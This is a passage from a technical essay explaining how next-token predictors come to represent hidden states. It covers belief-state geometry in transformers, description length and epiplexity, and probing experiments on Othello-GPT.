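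Across all possible opening sequences, the observer passes through seven belief states. In three of them, the observer is certain which state the source is in, and in the other four it is not. The source itself needs only three states, because generating the sequence doesn't require inferring the current state. Predicting a process therefore usually requires more states than generating it, even for an observer who knows exactly how the process works.

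The example also shows why the definition of a causal state requires *all* futures to match. After 0, 1, a random bit always follows. After 1, 0, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next-token probabilities are the same, so a predictor could merge the two cases without increasing its loss on the next token. But if that token is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that has merged the cases and kept no other record of the history can only assign a probability of one half to each value, for a loss of 1 bit where the minimum is zero. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that such merging is harmless only for a predictor that never has to look further ahead.

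### A fractal in the activations

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that learns from tokens alone comes to represent these beliefs. They chose processes small enough to calculate the right belief after every history, then looked for those beliefs in a transformer's activations.

One process was Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the current state's most likely token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075.

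An optimal predictor starts with equal probabilities for the three states. After the token A, its belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A raises the probability of the first state to about 0.975. If B comes second instead, the belief becomes about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), since the process may have changed state or one of the tokens may have been an unlikely one. No sequence of tokens removes all doubt, and longer histories keep producing new beliefs, so a generator with three states leads to infinitely many belief states.

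Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each of the three tokens squeezes the whole triangle into a smaller region nearer one corner. Repeating these squeezes in every possible order produces regions within regions, so the set of reachable beliefs is a fractal. The prediction that this fractal appears inside a network is demanding because it specifies fine detail that nobody put into the training data.

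Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. Its context was ten tokens long, and its activations at each position were a list of 64 numbers. They then used linear regression to find the best formula of the form

belief ≈ W × activations + c,

where the matrix W and the vector c are the same for every history. When they plotted the output of this formula for activations from the last layer, the fractal appeared.

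A flexible enough method can find almost any shape in 64 dimensions, so Shai and colleagues needed controls. They shuffled the beliefs among the histories, which kept the fractal as the target but broke its connection to the tokens. The regression then placed every point near the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the regression to 20% of the unshuffled histories and applied it to the other 80%, the fractal still appeared, with about the same error as before. The fractal was also absent at the start of training and became sharper as the loss fell.

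Even so, Mess3 is a weak test in one respect. Its three next-token probabilities determine the belief completely, so any network that predicts it well must have the information close to its output. The experiment shows that the network represents this information linearly, but it can't show that the network keeps anything beyond what the next token requires.

### Distinctions that the next token does not need

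Shai and colleagues used the Random-Random-XOR process, which repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same. The process has five states, but an observer who doesn't know where a cycle begins can pass through 36 belief states. Many of these give the same next-token probabilities. For instance, the second bit is random whether the first was 0 or 1, but an optimal predictor must still keep track of the first because the third depends on both.

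For every pair of belief states, Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the two in the network's representation, between the true beliefs, and between the next-token probabilities. Distances between true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's distances (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token probabilities accounted for only 31%. The network represented many histories differently even though predicting the next token did not require it.

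However, the regression recovered the beliefs only from the activations of all the layers together, not from any single layer, including the last. This is reasonable, since the last layer only has to produce the next-token probabilities, and distinctions that don't affect those can disappear before then. Using all the layers also gives the regression many more inputs, which makes a good fit easier to obtain than for Mess3.

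Both results show only that the beliefs can be decoded from the activations, because Shai and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations changes the predictions. They also mention a transformer with every parameter set by hand that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. So good prediction does not require the linear layout that training produces.

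The theorem also doesn't require a transformer to work anything out in advance. A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and passes a single list of numbers forward, so it can't recover anything it leaves out of that list. To predict optimally, it must carry every distinction that could matter later. A transformer keeps its whole context available, and later positions can use attention to look back at earlier tokens. In principle, it could wait until the third bit of a cycle is due and only then look up the first two.

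### How later tokens shape earlier activations

The training loss at each position depends only on the prediction of the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) investigates how this training can produce features that are useless for predicting that token. A feature here is a fact that a network represents along some direction in its activations.

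They divide the training signal that reaches a given set of activations into three parts:

- *Direct learning* comes from the prediction of the next token at the same position.
- *Pre-caching* comes from predictions at later positions. These can use earlier activations through attention, so gradient descent adjusts the earlier activations to make them more useful.
- *Circuit sharing* comes from the fact that a transformer applies the same parameters at every position. If a feature is useful somewhere, the parameters that compute it will compute it elsewhere too.

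The three parts add up exactly to the full gradient, so Rofin and colleagues could switch off pre-caching or circuit sharing and see what the network failed to learn. They prevented pre-caching by stopping the loss at each position from adjusting activations at other positions. They prevented circuit sharing by giving the early and late positions separate parameters.

In one task, a sequence begins with random tokens and then continues with tokens drawn from those that appeared most often in the random part. Knowing the most frequent token so far can't help predict the random part, which is unpredictable, but it is essential for predicting what follows. An ordinary two-layer transformer represented this token from early on. With both pre-caching and circuit sharing switched off, probes recovered it much less well during the random part, and restoring either one improved recovery.

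In a harder version, the network had to output the token that had most often followed "A". In the natural two-layer solution, each position first records whether the token before it was "A", and later positions then collect the marked tokens. The mark doesn't help at the position that records it. Networks trained without pre-caching never learned the task.

Rofin and colleagues also examined a transformer trained on lists of moves from random games of Othello, a board game in which the position determines the legal moves. In any position, the contents of some squares do not affect which moves are legal next. They trained the network, then repeated the training with the same data in the same order to measure how far each part of the gradient moved the network towards its final representation of every square. Direct learning had a clear positive influence on the representation of squares that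 affected the next move. Its influence on the other squares was indistinguishable from zero, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to their representation. Probes could read these other squares better than chance, though less accurately than the squares that mattered, so a network can represent the board in more detail where the next token depends on it.

They repeated the experiment on small transformers trained on simple children's stories. Preventing pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a large difference. Yet probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations worked about equally well with and without pre-caching, so simple syntax did not depend on it. However, partway through training, pre-caching began to influence the feature for how far into the story a token came.

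Rofin and colleagues could not repeat the training on a larger model, Google's Gemma 2. Instead, they removed its features one at a time and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. Features related to programming and other formal text were especially common at both extremes, either affecting mostly later predictions or hardly affecting them. This fits the idea that formal text often requires a model to record information well before using it.

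### A map of position and time

A walk on a grid can separate the information needed to predict the next token from the information needed to predict the whole future. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, Brenner, Knösche and Scherf (2026) trained transformers on the moves of a walker that goes left, right, up or down and must arrive at a fixed endpoint after 20 steps. All walks that meet this condition are equally likely. The network receives up to eight moves and never the coordinates.

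Suppose the walker must return to its starting point after 20 moves, and its first four are right, up, right, down. It is now two squares to the right of the start with 16 moves remaining. The next move is left with probability 0.316, right with probability 0.191, and up or down with probability 0.246 each. Moving up, right, right, down gives the same probabilities for every future, because a predictor needs to track only the walker's position and the number of moves remaining.

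Predicting the next move often requires less than this. Whenever the walker is back at its starting point, all four moves are equally likely, whatever the time. In another version, Brenner and colleagues placed obstacles so that at three different positions the walker could only go up or down, with equal probability. The probabilities of longer sequences of moves differ among these positions, because one of them is the endpoint.

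In networks with one or two layers, the activations just after the first attention step encoded the walker's position and the time in a simple form. Brenner and colleagues reconstructed the activations from three numbers: the horizontal and vertical displacements, each divided by the number of moves so far, and the logarithm of that number. These accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary probe provides, because it shows that the activations contain little besides position and time. The network also distinguished the three positions between the obstacles.

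The network's attention step averaged all the moves so far, giving each nearly equal weight. The network represented left and right as opposite directions in its activations, and likewise up and down, so opposite moves cancelled in the average. The result was the net displacement divided by the number of moves. Averaging also discarded the order of the moves, which is irrelevant to prediction.

Networks trained on walks with different endpoints had almost the same representation at this stage, with a similarity of 0.95 to 0.97, where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. Later processing converted the shared map into next-move probabilities for each version, and their representations became much less alike.

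Brenner and colleagues then trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. These reached the same minimal loss, and linear probes could recover position and time from them too. But the networks mixed this information with other variation and had no separate stage that contained little besides the map. Two networks can therefore make the same perfect predictions and keep the same distinctions but organise them differently.

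The walker is an easy case because the full list of moves determines its position exactly. The network has to add up the moves, but it never has to infer a state from ambiguous evidence.

### Updating beliefs in parallel

When the evidence is ambiguous, as in Mess3, the exact update processes tokens in order because each token's effect depends on the belief before it. An attention step, however, processes all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how a one-layer transformer deals with this difference. Several of the researchers work at Simplex, the group that ran the 2024 experiments.

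They found that attention computes an approximation. It starts from the belief that an observer would have without reading any tokens, and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only evidence:

starting belief + Σ (belief from one token alone − starting belief).

Older tokens count for less, since the process may have changed state since then. In a version of Mess3 that moves to each of the other states with probability 0.15, the theory predicts that a token's weight falls by a factor of 0.55 with each step back, and the network's attention weights followed this closely. The sums also form a fractal, but it is visibly different from the true one. The second part of the layer, which processes each position separately, then bends it into approximately the right shape.

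The theory also predicted that networks with a single attention unit, or head, would do worse on some processes. If a process changes state often enough, a token's influence alternates between positive and negative with each step back. One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head did predict such processes less well, and adding a second head solved the problem. The sum matched the intermediate activations best when states emitted their favourite token between 20% and 60% of the time. It matched less well outside that range, which excludes the Mess3 process of 2024, at 85%.

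### Several processes at once

Belief states can get large. Five processes with three states each, running side by side, have 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states, and a belief over all of them takes 242 numbers, because the last probability follows from the others. If the processes are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities, so two numbers per process are enough, or ten in total.

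In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five such processes, with one token for each combination of their outputs. Nothing in the 432 tokens indicated that five processes had generated them. After training, about 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and each process had its own nearly separate set of directions. The result was similar in networks with 480 dimensions, more than enough to represent the full belief.

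They also tested what happens when this shortcut loses information. They gave each token a fixed probability of being replaced with a random one. An observer can't tell which tokens are genuine, and this uncertainty links the beliefs about the five processes, so ten numbers are no longer enough for optimal prediction. The networks still settled into about ten dimensions within a few hundred steps of training. With a lot of noise, they slowly expanded later and recovered the missing information, but with a little noise they stayed near the factored form. A trained network may therefore settle on a simpler model than the optimal one when the simpler model predicts almost as well.

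Processes that influence each other can sometimes be separated in the same way. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on sequences in which two simulated agents respond to each other's actions. Linear regression recovered the right belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992.

Ehrlich and colleagues then ran the intervention that the 2024 experiments lacked. In the network's activations, they replaced the part representing the belief about one agent with the corresponding part from a different history. If the network relied on these activations, its next-token probabilities should shift to those calculated exactly from the altered belief. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between the original probabilities and the calculated ones. For this process, then, the belief states were both decodable and used by the network. Steering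 did not work well for every process they tried.

They also found that a predictor can need more dimensions when part of the interaction is hidden. For one pair of agents, the exact belief needed 8 dimensions when the network received both agents' actions but about 22 when it received only one agent's, because the beliefs about the two agents were no longer separable. The trained networks also used more dimensions when one agent's actions were hidden, 27 on average instead of 16. Ordinary text leaves out much of what its writers thought and did, so beliefs about its hidden causes may often be inseparable in the same way.

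### From small processes to language

The 2024 experiments used processes with only three to five states and two or three tokens. Shalizi and Crutchfield's theorems assume that the process is stationary (its statistics don't change over time) and that its probabilities are known exactly, neither of which is true of language.

Shai and colleagues replied in 2024 that a hidden Markov model can represent any collection of token sequences if the model can have infinitely many states and needn't be stationary. That is correct, but it makes the framework less informative, because a model with a separate state for every history would qualify and would have no structure worth discovering. The interesting claim is that language has a compact set of causes that a network can find. The mathematics can't establish this, because it is a claim about language.

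The size of the belief is also an obstacle. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that even for a realistic board game, a belief over all positions would need more dimensions than a network has. The network must therefore compress the belief. Factoring is one way to do this, and the 2026 experiments show that small transformers tend to use it, but nobody has shown that the causes of ordinary text separate that cleanly.

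The theorem also doesn't specify how an optimal predictor must represent the histories it has to distinguish. It could use an orderly map, a disorganized set of numbers or a verbatim copy of the text, since it may also distinguish histories that belong to the same causal state. A transformer already has such a copy in its context. The experiments on Mess3 and the grid walker are valuable because they found orderly representations that the theorem doesn't require.

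Causal states do not have to resemble the mechanism that produced the text. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences with the same probabilities, so no amount of text can distinguish them. The causal state leaves out any fact about the writer or the world that never affects a later token, even if that fact was essential to producing the text.

The theorem covers only perfect predictors. The earlier predictor that merged the openings 0, 1 and 1, 0 discarded one bit of information about its place in the cycle. If it predicts as well as it can from then on, its expected extra loss, summed over the whole text, is one bit, however long the text is. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that is 0.001 bits per token, so a network very close to optimal could still fail to distinguish the two openings.

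The theorem does not account for how difficult the computation is. A predictor that stores the number 8633 from Yudkowsky's list has kept every distinction it needs, even though it has not yet factored the number.

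## Which structure a learner with limited computing power extracts

To predict the factors of 8633, a predictor needs both a method and enough time to carry it out. A theory older than that of causal states takes into account the length of a predictor's program but not its running time, and its ideal predictor learns every regularity that a computer program can express. A predictor with limited time may learn much less structure than the process that produced the text contains, but it may also learn more.

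### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string and then stops. A million zeros have very low complexity because one line of code prints them. The first million digits of π also have very low complexity, although they look random. Changing the programming language changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

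Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits has a program that saves more than 10 bits. No algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program (the Kolmogorov complexity) for every string, because that would require knowing which candidate programs eventually stop.

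In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff based a predictor on the same idea. It combines the predictions of every possible program, and a program of ℓ bits starts with weight 2⁻ˡ, so short programs count for more. The probability of a text x is then

S(x) = Σ 2⁻ˡ⁽ᑫ⁾ q(x), summed over all programs q,

where ℓ(q) is the length of q and q(x) is the probability it gives the text. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, from which Delétang and colleagues derive a bound:

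−log₂ S(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ(q).

If the best program for predicting some text is 5,000 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 5,000 bits more than that program in total, however long the text is. Over a million tokens, that is at most 0.005 bits per token.

This is the argument from hard text, assuming unlimited computing power. Solomonoff's predictor would learn to factor Yudkowsky's products, because trial division is a short program. But no computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, and a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token.

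### A rule against a table

Jorma Rissanen's principle of minimum description length replaces the search over all programs with a comparison between particular models. The best model H of some data x is the one with the smallest total

L(H) − log₂ P(x | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and the other term is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the model.

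Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 = 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so it takes log₂ 113 = 6.82 bits to write down.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer equally likely | almost none | 87,087 |
| Table of all the answers | 87,087 | 0 |
| Table that uses a + b = b + a | about 44,000 | 0 |
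| `(a + b) % 113` | 104 | 0 |

The rule takes 13 characters at 8 bits each, or 104 bits, not counting the Python interpreter, which both the rule and the tables would need. Even if the rule took 1,000 bits to describe, it would be shorter than a table of 147 answers. It also gives the answers to questions missing from the data, which a full table cannot do.

The comparison doesn't prove that a network will learn the rule. Gradient descent lowers the loss, which corresponds to the bits needed to encode the data but doesn't include the length of the shortest description of what the network has learned. The network also has the same number of parameters whether it learns a rule or a table. A network that has memorised every answer in its training data has the same training loss as one that computes the answers by addition.

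*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that even if someone could calculate a model's Kolmogorov complexity efficiently, minimising it would be another problem. Gradient descent makes small changes to one network rather than comparing whole programs, so it may never reach a short rule if no partial version of the rule lowers the loss.

When questions rarely repeat, training indirectly favours learning the rule over memorising answers, because memorised answers don't help with new questions. Small networks trained on addition modulo 113 can learn to calculate the answers, but it took experiments to find that out.

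### Adding the size of the model

Description length also gives a stricter way to judge the 2023 results in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. In the main comparison, Chinchilla reduced greyscale image patches to 48.0% of their size, against 58.5% for PNG, and speech to 21.0%, against 30.3% for FLAC. (The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

Chinchilla compressed the images and speech by adapting to the patterns within each stretch of 2,048 bytes, without changing its parameters. Small transformers trained only on Wikipedia could not do the same. One with 3.2 million parameters more than doubled the size of both.

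But decompressing the file also requires the model. At two bytes per parameter, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed file together are about 140 times as large as the original gigabyte. At the compression rates measured on Wikipedia, Chinchilla and its compressed file would together be smaller than gzip's output only for more than about 580 gigabytes of similar text. The small transformer reduced Wikipedia to 17.7% of its size, counting its own parameters, although it had trained on the first tenth of the same file. Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters add more bits than they save.

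However, counting the storage for every parameter overstates how much a network has learned. An untrained Chinchilla would also take up 140 gigabytes, even though a few lines of code could generate its random starting values.

### Sending the training run

Prequential coding, short for "predictive sequential", avoids sending the parameters. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) traces it to work by Philip Dawid in 1984 and Rissanen. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network and the same training program, then repeat three steps:

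1. The sender encodes the next piece of data using the network's current predictions.
2. The receiver decodes it with an identical network.
3. Both train their networks on that piece, so the networks remain identical.

At the end, the receiver has all the data and the trained network. The length of the code is the network's loss on each piece of data before training on it, summed over the whole run, plus the length of the training program. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier used this method in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) to encode the labels of MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The code was 4,100 bits long, about 2% of the uncompressed size, and the network classified 99.5% of the test images correctly.

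The loss curve also gives an estimate of how much the network has learned. Suppose the loss is 6 bits per token for the first 10,000 tokens, 4 bits for the next 90,000 and 3 bits for the last 900,000. The prequential code for all million tokens takes 3.12 million bits, while the final network could have encoded them in 3 million. The difference, 120,000 bits, is the estimated description length of the network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this as the area between the loss curve and its final level. The area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for a very simple pattern, because the loss drops almost at once.

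For years it was unclear whether the extra bits were enough to describe the network. In October 2026, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proved that they are in one sense, because they set an upper limit on the length of a code for the trained parameters. That code depends on already knowing which parameters the training algorithm tends to produce from the given inputs, so the result doesn't measure the length of the shortest program that would make the same predictions. The estimate also doesn't show what the network has learned, since a grammar and a long list of common names could each account for 120,000 bits.

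### Structure within a time limit

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, combined description length with a limit on running time. Let X be a random dataset, and consider every program P that can calculate the probability of a dataset, and generate datasets with those probabilities, within T steps. The best of them is the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

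where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over possible datasets. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, short for "epistemic complexity", and measures structure. The average number of bits still needed to specify the data is its *time-bounded entropy*, and measures randomness.

A long series of coin flips has almost no epiplexity, because no program can predict it better than a tiny one that gives every outcome the same probability. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either quantity, while a novel or a collection of proofs has both.

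A longer program is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it adds. In the earlier example, following proofs saved about 0.017 bits per token, which comes to 17 billion bits over a trillion tokens. The best description would therefore include a program for following proofs if it was fast enough and smaller than about two gigabytes. This supports the argument from hard text, since a small saving per token can justify a large program.

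Finzi and colleagues can't search over all programs, so they train many networks and estimate the length of each one as a program. One estimate is the area under the loss curve. A more careful estimate comes from training a student network on text generated by a teacher network and encoding only the difference between their predictions. The first estimate is usually several times higher, but the two rank datasets similarly.

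Researchers compared web text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Web text had the most epiplexity and images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images counted as random. They also derived a formula for the area under the loss curve when computation is unlimited. For a trillion tokens of text, it gives about 11 gigabytes of structure, or roughly 3% of the total description.

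### A short generator with nothing to learn

A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string. Cryptographers call it secure if no polynomial-time test can tell its output from coin flips, except with a negligible advantage. (In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.) Finzi and colleagues prove that if such a generator turns k bits into n bits, then for any polynomial-time predictor

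time-bounded entropy ≥ n − 2 − n·ε(k),

epiplexity ≤ c + n·ε(k),

where ε(k) is the advantage of the best test and c is a constant.

Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output has a million. With unlimited time, a predictor could try every seed and discard those that don't match the output so far, so its total loss would be at most 256 bits. An efficient predictor can't do noticeably better than guessing, so its loss is almost a million bits.

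The proof uses a good predictor to test whether a string came from the generator. A model that treats the output as coin flips gives every n-bit string the probability 2⁻ⁿ. Suppose an efficient model gives some strings a probability at least 2ᵗ times higher. Since probabilities add up to 1, there are at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ such strings, and a truly random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ, or about one in a million for t = 20. If the generator's outputs were among these strings noticeably more often, checking the model's probability would efficiently distinguish them from random strings, which contradicts the generator's security.

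Summing these bounds over every t shows that the model saves less than 2 + n·ε(k) bits on average. A program that assumes coin flips already gives a total description length of n + c bits. The random part takes up nearly all of those bits, so almost none are left for structure.

The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. If they do exist, the entropy floor can be far below any loss that a practical predictor could reach. In the example, the floor is at most 0.000256 bits per bit of output, but the achievable loss is about 1. A network would learn nothing about the generating process, even with more training text, although the process is simple and learning it would reduce the loss almost to zero.

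### Gliders

Conway's Game of Life can have the opposite effect. The game runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These are the only rules, but patterns of cells behave like objects. Some, such as blocks, stay still, and others oscillate. A glider, made of five live cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal.

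Suppose a lone glider starts on a large empty grid in Conway's Game of Life, and the task is to predict the grid after 4,000 steps. A predictor with enough time can apply the rules 4,000 times, while one with less time can recognise the glider and move it 1,000 squares diagonally. With many objects on the grid, the faster method also has to include how each type of object moves and what happens when objects collide. This program is longer than the rules of the game and describes objects, such as gliders, that are not in the rules.

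Finzi and colleagues call a system emergent in this sense if it meets two conditions. Predicting one step requires about the same amount of structure from a predictor with less computing power as from one with more. Predicting many steps requires more structure from the predictor with less computing power, and the difference grows with the size of the grid. They have not proved that the Game of Life meets both conditions, and they think a proof would be difficult.

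Finzi and colleagues experimented with simpler systems called elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations. A rule assigns a next value of 0 or 1 to each combination, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. The researchers trained transformers to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps.

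| Rule | Behaviour | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Repeating patterns | The loss quickly reached its minimum |
| 30 | Apparently random | The loss hardly moved |
| 54 | Moving, colliding patterns | The loss kept falling slowly |

Rule 54 had by far the most epiplexity of the three rules, even though all three are equally short. A program's length is therefore a poor predictor of how much a network will learn from its output.

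Another experiment compared two ways of predicting 64 steps of rule 54. Some transformers predicted the final row directly, while others also predicted rows along the way. The most detailed version wrote out every fourth row, 16 in all. With small compute budgets, direct prediction gave shorter total descriptions, and its epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Beyond a certain budget, the 16-stage version suddenly became better, and both total description length and epiplexity dropped sharply. Versions with two, four or eight stages never had an advantage.

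Finzi and colleagues think that the 16-stage networks learned to apply the rule itself, while the others learned about more and more types of moving patterns, such as gliders. The measurements fit this interpretation, but they estimate only how much the networks learned. Finding out whether a network represents gliders would require looking for them in its activations.

### Inferring what the writer left out

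A predictor may also need more structure because the text omits something the writer knew. The observer of the repeating source needed extra belief states for a similar reason, and Finzi and colleagues show that inferring the missing information can also require extra algorithms.

In the easier task, the generating program randomly chooses how likely each of eight symbols is to follow each of the others. It writes these probabilities in eight lists, one for each current symbol. It then deletes h of the lists but still uses all eight sets of probabilities to produce 512 symbols. A predictor can look up the probabilities in the remaining lists. It has to estimate the missing ones by counting which symbols have followed which so far, a method the generating program never uses.

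When only some of the lists were missing, the trained transformer's loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that uses both methods. It learned to look up probabilities first and to estimate the missing ones later. Epiplexity was higher in these cases than when all or none of the lists were missing, since those cases each require only one method. The match between the measured and theoretical loss is better evidence for a particular algorithm than a general fall in loss would be.

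The harder task used rule 30. The generating program applied the rule four times to a random row of 32 cells, then hid up to five cells of the original row. With h hidden cells, there are 2ʰ possible original rows, and the transformer's total loss on the final row settled at h bits, the theoretical minimum. With five hidden cells, the loss was 5 bits, compared with 32 bits for guessing every cell of the final row.

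The computation needed to reach the minimum grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if the network tries every possible original and rules out those that conflict with the cells it has already seen. Estimated epiplexity also increased with h, although the generating program only applied a rule and deleted some cells. The detective story has the same asymmetry, since the author can choose the murderer first but the reader has to work backwards from the clues.

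### Prime products again

A predictor therefore doesn't have to compute what the generating process computed. A learner with limited computing power may find no structure in the output of a simple process, develop methods that the process never used, or replace the process with a faster description of its effects. Yudkowsky's list of products and their prime factors can lead to any of these outcomes, depending on the size of the primes.

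With unlimited computation, the order of the numbers makes no difference to the total loss. There are 210 pairs of different two-digit primes, so a random pair contains log₂ 210 ≈ 7.7 bits. Whether the primes or their product come first, the predictor's loss is 7.7 bits on whatever comes first and zero on the rest, provided that it can factor the product.

For a predictor with limited computing power, the order of the data can matter a great deal. Finzi and colleagues prove this for one-way permutations, assuming they exist. These permutations rearrange all the strings of a given length in a way that is easy to compute but hard to undo. Finzi and colleagues also trained transformers on eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to reverse. The transformers reached the minimum loss when predicting forwards, but not when recovering the original row.

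A network can also learn more from the harder order. When Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games with the final position written before the moves, both the loss and the epiplexity were higher than with the moves first. After further training on 50,000 examples, the networks trained with the position first were better at judging which side was ahead and equally good at chess puzzles.

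To predict a list of products of two-digit primes and their factors, a network could store all 210 products or learn trial division, but either is more than the writer of the list needed. It could also use only the size of the number. The largest two-digit prime is 97, so the smaller factor of 8633 must be at least 8633/97 = 89. It must also be below the square root of 8633, about 92.9, and 89 is the only prime in that range. A model can therefore give the right answer without testing whether anything divides 8633. For 2021, which is 43 × 47, the same rule leaves six candidates, and a model that treats them as equally likely has a loss of 2.6 bits. A correct answer for 8633 is weak evidence that a model can factor, so products with several candidates make a better test.

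If the primes are hundreds of digits long, no table could hold their products, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for factoring those products on an ordinary computer. If no such method exists, a network can still learn how long the factors are and that they are odd, but it will predict the remaining digits of the first factor little better than chance. Once the first factor is given, finding the second only requires dividing the product by it, so training would still reward learning to divide, even though the writer of the list never had to.

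## Reading the hidden state: experiments with games, puzzles and programs

A correct prediction of 89 after 8633 doesn't show how the network computed it, so researchers have to examine the activations. Board games, puzzles and small programs are convenient for this because a few lines of code can compute the true state after every token, which researchers can then compare with what they find in the network.

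### How to train and score a probe

The network's parameters stay fixed throughout. A researcher runs the network on many texts, saves its activations at some layer, and labels each set of activations with the fact of interest, such as whether a certain square is empty, black or white. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from the activations, and scores it by its accuracy on texts it was not trained on. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings.

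The simplest probe is linear. If there are 512 activations and three possible labels, it calculates three weighted sums of the activations and picks the label with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 53% of squares are empty, a probe that always answers "empty" is right 53% of the time. Even a network with random parameters preserves some information about its input, so researchers also train probes on an untrained network of the same design. Only the improvement over the untrained network's score can come from what the trained network learned.

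### When the probe learns the fact itself

Suppose a network trained on noughts and crosses stores only a list of the moves. A powerful probe could learn that crosses makes the odd-numbered moves, and use this to predict who holds each square. The probe would be very accurate even though the network never computed the position. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists this among the concerns about large probes.

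Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To check a probe that identifies parts of speech, a researcher creates a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and trains a new probe on these labels. The network can't have learned the random labels, so the new probe has to memorise them. The original probe's selectivity is its accuracy minus the new probe's accuracy on the control task. On parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy.

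Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve a control task by returning each word's label from the training set. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained network. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on both the power of the probe and how easily the activations reveal which word is present.

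Even a highly selective probe can't show that the network uses what the probe finds, so researchers also need interventions.

### Othello from a list of moves

The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so knowing who played on a square doesn't tell you who holds it now.

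Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations*. Each token named one of the 60 squares where a player can move, and nothing in the data described the board or the rules. After training, the network's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To test for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

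They then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate that each type of probe reached at any layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on about 140,000 championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on 20 million random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on the untrained network, so its extra power alone doesn't explain its 1.7% error rate on the trained network. A probe could decode the board from the trained network, but apparently only if it was nonlinear.

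The opening position illustrates what an intervention should do. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4, where the letter gives the row. If Black plays C5, the disc on D5 turns black. An experimenter could then change the activations to represent D5 as white again, without changing the list of moves.

| Board | White's discs | Legal moves for White |
|---|---|---|
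| Actual | E4 | C4, C6, E6 |
| Edited | D5, E4 | B5, C4, D3, E6, F5 |

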